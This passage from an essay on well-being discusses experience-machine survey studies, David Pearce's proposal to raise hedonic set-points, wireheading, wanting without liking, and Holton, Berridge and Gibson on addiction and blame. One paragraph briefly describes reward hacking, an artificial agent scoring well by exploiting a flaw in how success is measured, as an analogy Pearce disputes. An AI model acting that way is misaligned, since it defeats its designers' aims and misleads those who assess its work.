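Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the thought experiment in a 2010 paper. He asked students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives inside an experience machine, then asked whether they would like to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose to return to reality when he told them nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

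De Brigard attributes people's refusal of Nozick's machine to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what we already have because we have it. On this view, they refuse because they are attached to their present lives, whether or not those lives are real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also suggests that people may be avoiding risk, and points to users who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

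The samples were small. Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) gives 24 students for each version, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent amounts to one student. The prison result is also weak evidence about the value of reality, since prison would be miserable. The Internet Encyclopedia nevertheless gives only the prison figure, 13 per cent, as the result of De Brigard's reversal.

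Another objection, raised in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017), is that reversing the choice only moves the bias to the other side, because the machine is now the status quo. In Weijers's test of Nozick's original version, 84 per cent chose reality, compared with 54 per cent when the choice was reversed. For a rough calculation, suppose that the bias adds the same number of points to whichever life people already have. The bias would then be 15 points, and 69 per cent would choose reality without it. The two studies used different people and different wording, so the exact figure means little. But if people had no preference apart from the bias, reversing the choice should have cut support for reality from 84 to 16 per cent.

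Weijers tried to cancel out status quo bias by asking 82 people to choose between an experience machine and reality for a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in each. Of these, 54.5 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's version. Weijers attributes about 16 percentage points of the increase to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to balancing the status quo, so by his figures status quo bias explains less than a third of the change.

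*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) reports that hedonists conclude from such results that there is no widespread intuition against their theory. But in the story about Boris, nearly all of his best experiences had happened in the machine, so people who chose the machine for him may have thought that reality was good for him but that so much extra pleasure was better. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

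The Internet Encyclopedia criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. This seems to have made little difference, because when Rowland asked people to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said that it didn't matter. A more serious problem is that Boris gave up no pleasure by living in reality, so even someone who was 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters would choose reality, in case she was wrong. Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

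Some of that weight may come from attachment to family and friends. In a later survey, Weijers found that 42 per cent of 140 people thought it would be best for them to accept a place in a machine. In another group of 101, who imagined that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines, the figure was 68 per cent. In both scenarios, the machine would provide improved versions of their loved ones, so many people seem to have wanted the real ones. Hedonists can offer another explanation, which is that life outside would be lonelier and less pleasant once their family and friends had left.

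### Pearce on stimulation and mood

Pleasure could also be induced without cutting anyone off from the world. The philosopher David Pearce argues for this in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (1999, revised 2026). He wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, and objects that critics keep confusing this aim with putting people in the position of the rat that presses a lever for current. He proposes to raise the hedonic set-point, the level to which a person's mood tends to return after good and bad events. People would still plan, work and care about each other, but feel better.

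Suppose that a visit from a friend feels like 6 to someone, paperwork like 1 and touching a hot stove like −8. If her mood improves by 10 across the board, these become 16, 11 and 2, and her order of preference stays the same. But if an electrode instead adds 20 to pressing a button that used to be worth 0, she will prefer pressing the button to the visit.

This supports Pearce's distinction, but he also describes his aim as raising the floor of experience, which could shrink the differences between better and worse experiences. If nothing could feel worse than 0, the stove would feel like 0 and the paperwork like 1, and she would have little reason to pull her hand away. A higher mood is safest if it preserves those differences.

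Pearce argues that his goal is biologically possible because some people are already unusually happy and function well. He also cites twin studies that attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in long-term well-being to genes. Naturally happy people are good evidence that a high mood does not necessarily make people passive, but weaker evidence that we could safely give everyone that mood, especially since Pearce accepts that thousands of genetic variants contribute to it, each with a small effect. Some patients with OCD became hypomanic during brain stimulation, which shows that a raised mood can also be a symptom.

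He contrasts the rat with patients who have electrodes for severe depression. He writes that when the treatment works, they return to work and relationships and do not become obsessed with the current. Randomised trials have not yet established how much of the improvement the current causes. He also describes the rat as pressing until it dies, without mentioning that the rats that starved had only limited daily access to food.

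Pearce also replies to people who compare his project to "reward hacking", in which an artificial agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measured success. He answers that animals have no outside designer, and that pleasure is the organism's own evaluation of its state. This reply is not enough, because an evaluation can be wrong even if nobody designed it. For example, a starving person who enjoys saccharin still needs food. Pearce is more convincing when he warns that increasing liking while abolishing wanting would leave people content and unwilling to do anything.

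### Wanting without liking

The hedonist defence applies only to stimulation that feels pleasant. Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, raised this problem in *Are wireheads happy?* He describes eating one Pringle and then badly wanting another, although he found them no tastier than before. If an electrode acts mainly on wanting, he argues, someone could go to great trouble to have one implanted and end up with a strong urge to keep the current on but no happiness.

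Experiments on rats and people suggest that both can want something without liking it. If electrical brain stimulation gives someone no pleasure, then by the hedonist's standard it does her no good, and she wastes the time she spends pressing the button. The number of times patient B-19 pressed his button measures how much he wanted to press it, but a hedonist needs to know how much he enjoyed it.

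This objection does not apply to all wireheading. A few of Delgado's patients seem to have enjoyed the current, and opioids probably produce some real pleasure too. Hedonists can defend these cases as before.

People who think that well-being consists in getting what we want might defend an electrode that produces only wanting more easily than others can, since someone who presses the button gets what she wants. To say what was good for the woman with the thalamic electrode, they would also have to explain which of her desires counts, because she wanted the stimulator and begged others to limit her access to it.

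### Addictive desire and intention

The philosopher Richard Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge think that some desires have an unusual role in what people do. We weigh most desires against other considerations. Someone with a free Saturday might want both to swim and to finish an essay, and if she hears that the pool is dirty, she wants to swim less. An intention works differently, because once she has decided to swim, she packs her bag and goes unless something stops her.

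Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, argue that an addictive desire acts more like an intention than an ordinary desire. When a former smoker sees a packet of cigarettes, the desire leads fairly directly to smoking unless she resists it. She may expect no pleasure from the cigarette and believe that it will harm her, but these beliefs do not weaken the desire as they might weaken an ordinary one, such as a desire to swim.

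They explain this with a simple model of how an animal might learn what to eat. The animal keeps a running average of how good each food has been and updates it with every sample:

new average = old average + (latest value − old average) / number of samples

Suppose an animal has eaten four berries with an average value of 6, and the fifth is worth 11. The new average is 6 + (11 − 6)/5 = 7. One system in the brain calculates this correction of 1 and sends it to a second system, which controls eating. The second system increases the desire for whatever the animal seems to be eating at the time, regardless of where the correction came from.

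Holton and Berridge propose that dopamine carries the correction. A drug that raises dopamine directly would then increase the desire for the drug, however little good it did. On a learning account, the user wrongly believes the drug will be pleasant, and this belief makes her want it. Holton and Berridge's model involves no such belief, so correcting her beliefs leaves the desire in place. In their model, a second signal turns the stored desire into a craving when she encounters a cue. They suggest that this signal uses the chemical glutamate, but admit the evidence is "far from overwhelming".

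An experiment by Cindy Wyvell and Berridge supports the idea of a lasting change. They gave rats amphetamine and waited ten days. When the rats then heard a sound they associated with sugar, they pressed a lever for sugar twice as often as rats that had never had the drug. The earlier doses had strengthened the sound's effect, even though no drug remained in the rats' bodies. The result fits the model, but an experiment on rats and sugar cannot show whether human cravings behave like intentions.

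Holton and Berridge also argue that ordinary choice cannot explain relapse. Someone who has been through withdrawal knows how bad addiction is and no longer has to take the drug to avoid withdrawal. She should therefore be among the least likely to start again, but former users are much more likely to take the drug than people who never started. Whatever first led her to the drug may still be there, which weakens this comparison. Their better evidence is that cues often trigger relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

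### Hybrid intentions and blame

In *Reconciling the Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction*, a 2025 article for the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Quinn Gibson develops this idea, starting from R. Jay Wallace's distinction between desires like hunger and intentions. Such desires simply come to us, and we can step back and decide whether to act on them, while intentions result from deciding and control what we do until we revise them. Wallace classes addictive motivation with desires like hunger.

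Gibson thinks it belongs in neither group. As with hunger, the person does not choose it and it does not respond to her judgment, but it is stable and leads to action unless she stops it, as an intention does. He calls such states hybrid intentions.

Whether an addicted person has a very strong desire or a hybrid intention affects how far addiction excuses her. A very strong desire would sway her when she weighed her options, but a hybrid intention can keep her from weighing them at all, so her values may contribute little to what she does. Gibson treats this as an excuse that becomes stronger the closer the state is to real compulsion.

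Deliberation probably doesn't drop out completely, though. Buying heroin can mean finding money, calling a dealer and crossing a city, all of which take thought. With a hybrid intention, the user might have settled whether to take the drug but still have to work out how. But the journey also gives her many chances to reconsider, so the theory has to explain why she doesn't.

Dill and Holton argue in *The addict in us all* that anyone's self-control can fail when they deliberate, when they form an intention or when they carry it out. A drinker might persuade himself that one beer will do no harm. He might judge that he should stay sober but never resolve to, or he might resolve to and then drink at the bar anyway. Gibson's theory best describes a drinker who sees the bar and walks in before he has thought about it.

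Gibson also separates blaming someone for an action, which depends on whether she could have avoided it, from judging her character. He thinks being prone to hybrid intentions can count against a person's character, even if she is not to blame for becoming that way, because it makes it harder for her to live by her values. This argument is less persuasive. Someone who became addicted to painkillers after an operation may have excellent values and struggle to act on them. Chronic pain could have the same effect, and few people would call that a flaw in her character.

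### Incentives and the word "hijack"

People with addictions often respond to incentives, which would be hard to explain if they had no control. Holton and Berridge note that addicted airline pilots and anaesthetists are remarkably good at giving up once their employers find out, test them frequently at random, and will fire them if they fail a test. Smokers on a flight wait until it is over to smoke. The psychologist Gene Heyman examined national surveys and found that most people with addictions recover by their mid-thirties, often with little help.

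Pilots and anaesthetists have more to lose than most people, and usually more support, so their success does not show that anyone could stop under the same threat. Heyman himself argues that most of those who remain addicted also have other psychiatric illnesses. The evidence shows that many people can resist some of the time, especially when taking the drug has immediate and certain bad consequences. A vague worry about health is less effective, because one more dose will hardly change anything.

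In *The Science and Moral Psychology of Addiction* (2024), Gibson concludes that the disease model is false if it means that people with addictions take drugs involuntarily. He also argues that disease and moral failing are not the only ways to explain addiction. Someone may choose to take a drug, find it extremely hard not to, and deserve little blame.

The word "hijack" makes this middle position hard to express because it suggests that the person has lost control, as a pilot does when a plane is hijacked. Holton and Berridge also use the word, but for what drugs do to the dopamine system. People cannot control that system directly, but they may still be able to control what they do as a result. Similarly, people cannot stop the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion from looking unequal, but they can still measure them before cutting a piece of wood.

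The word "hacking" vividly describes bypass in the dopamine system, but when applied to a person it wrongly implies that they lack the control that pilots and smokers show. It also seems likely to discourage people from trying to stop, because those who believe they have no control have less reason to try, though Holton and Berridge do not measure the word's effect. Avoiding the word is also risky if people then assume that stopping is easy.

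If "hijack" is meant as a criticism, it must mean more than that a drug acts directly on the brain. Morphine after surgery does that, and so do antidepressants. A patient who takes morphine for two days and then stops has bypassed the normal route to relief without losing control of anything. Her doctors should watch for signs of addiction because addiction would harm her, not because morphine acts directly on her brain.

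Antidepressants may make someone's feelings more accurate. On Carruthers's view, a depressed person finds a blue sky flat, and she may find a visit from a friend flat too. If a drug helps her enjoy the visit again, her pleasure responds to something good that is really there, which is what Nozick wanted. A drug that removed her grief after the friend died would be harder to defend in this way, because the loss would be real. A hedonist could still recommend it, since the patient would suffer less.
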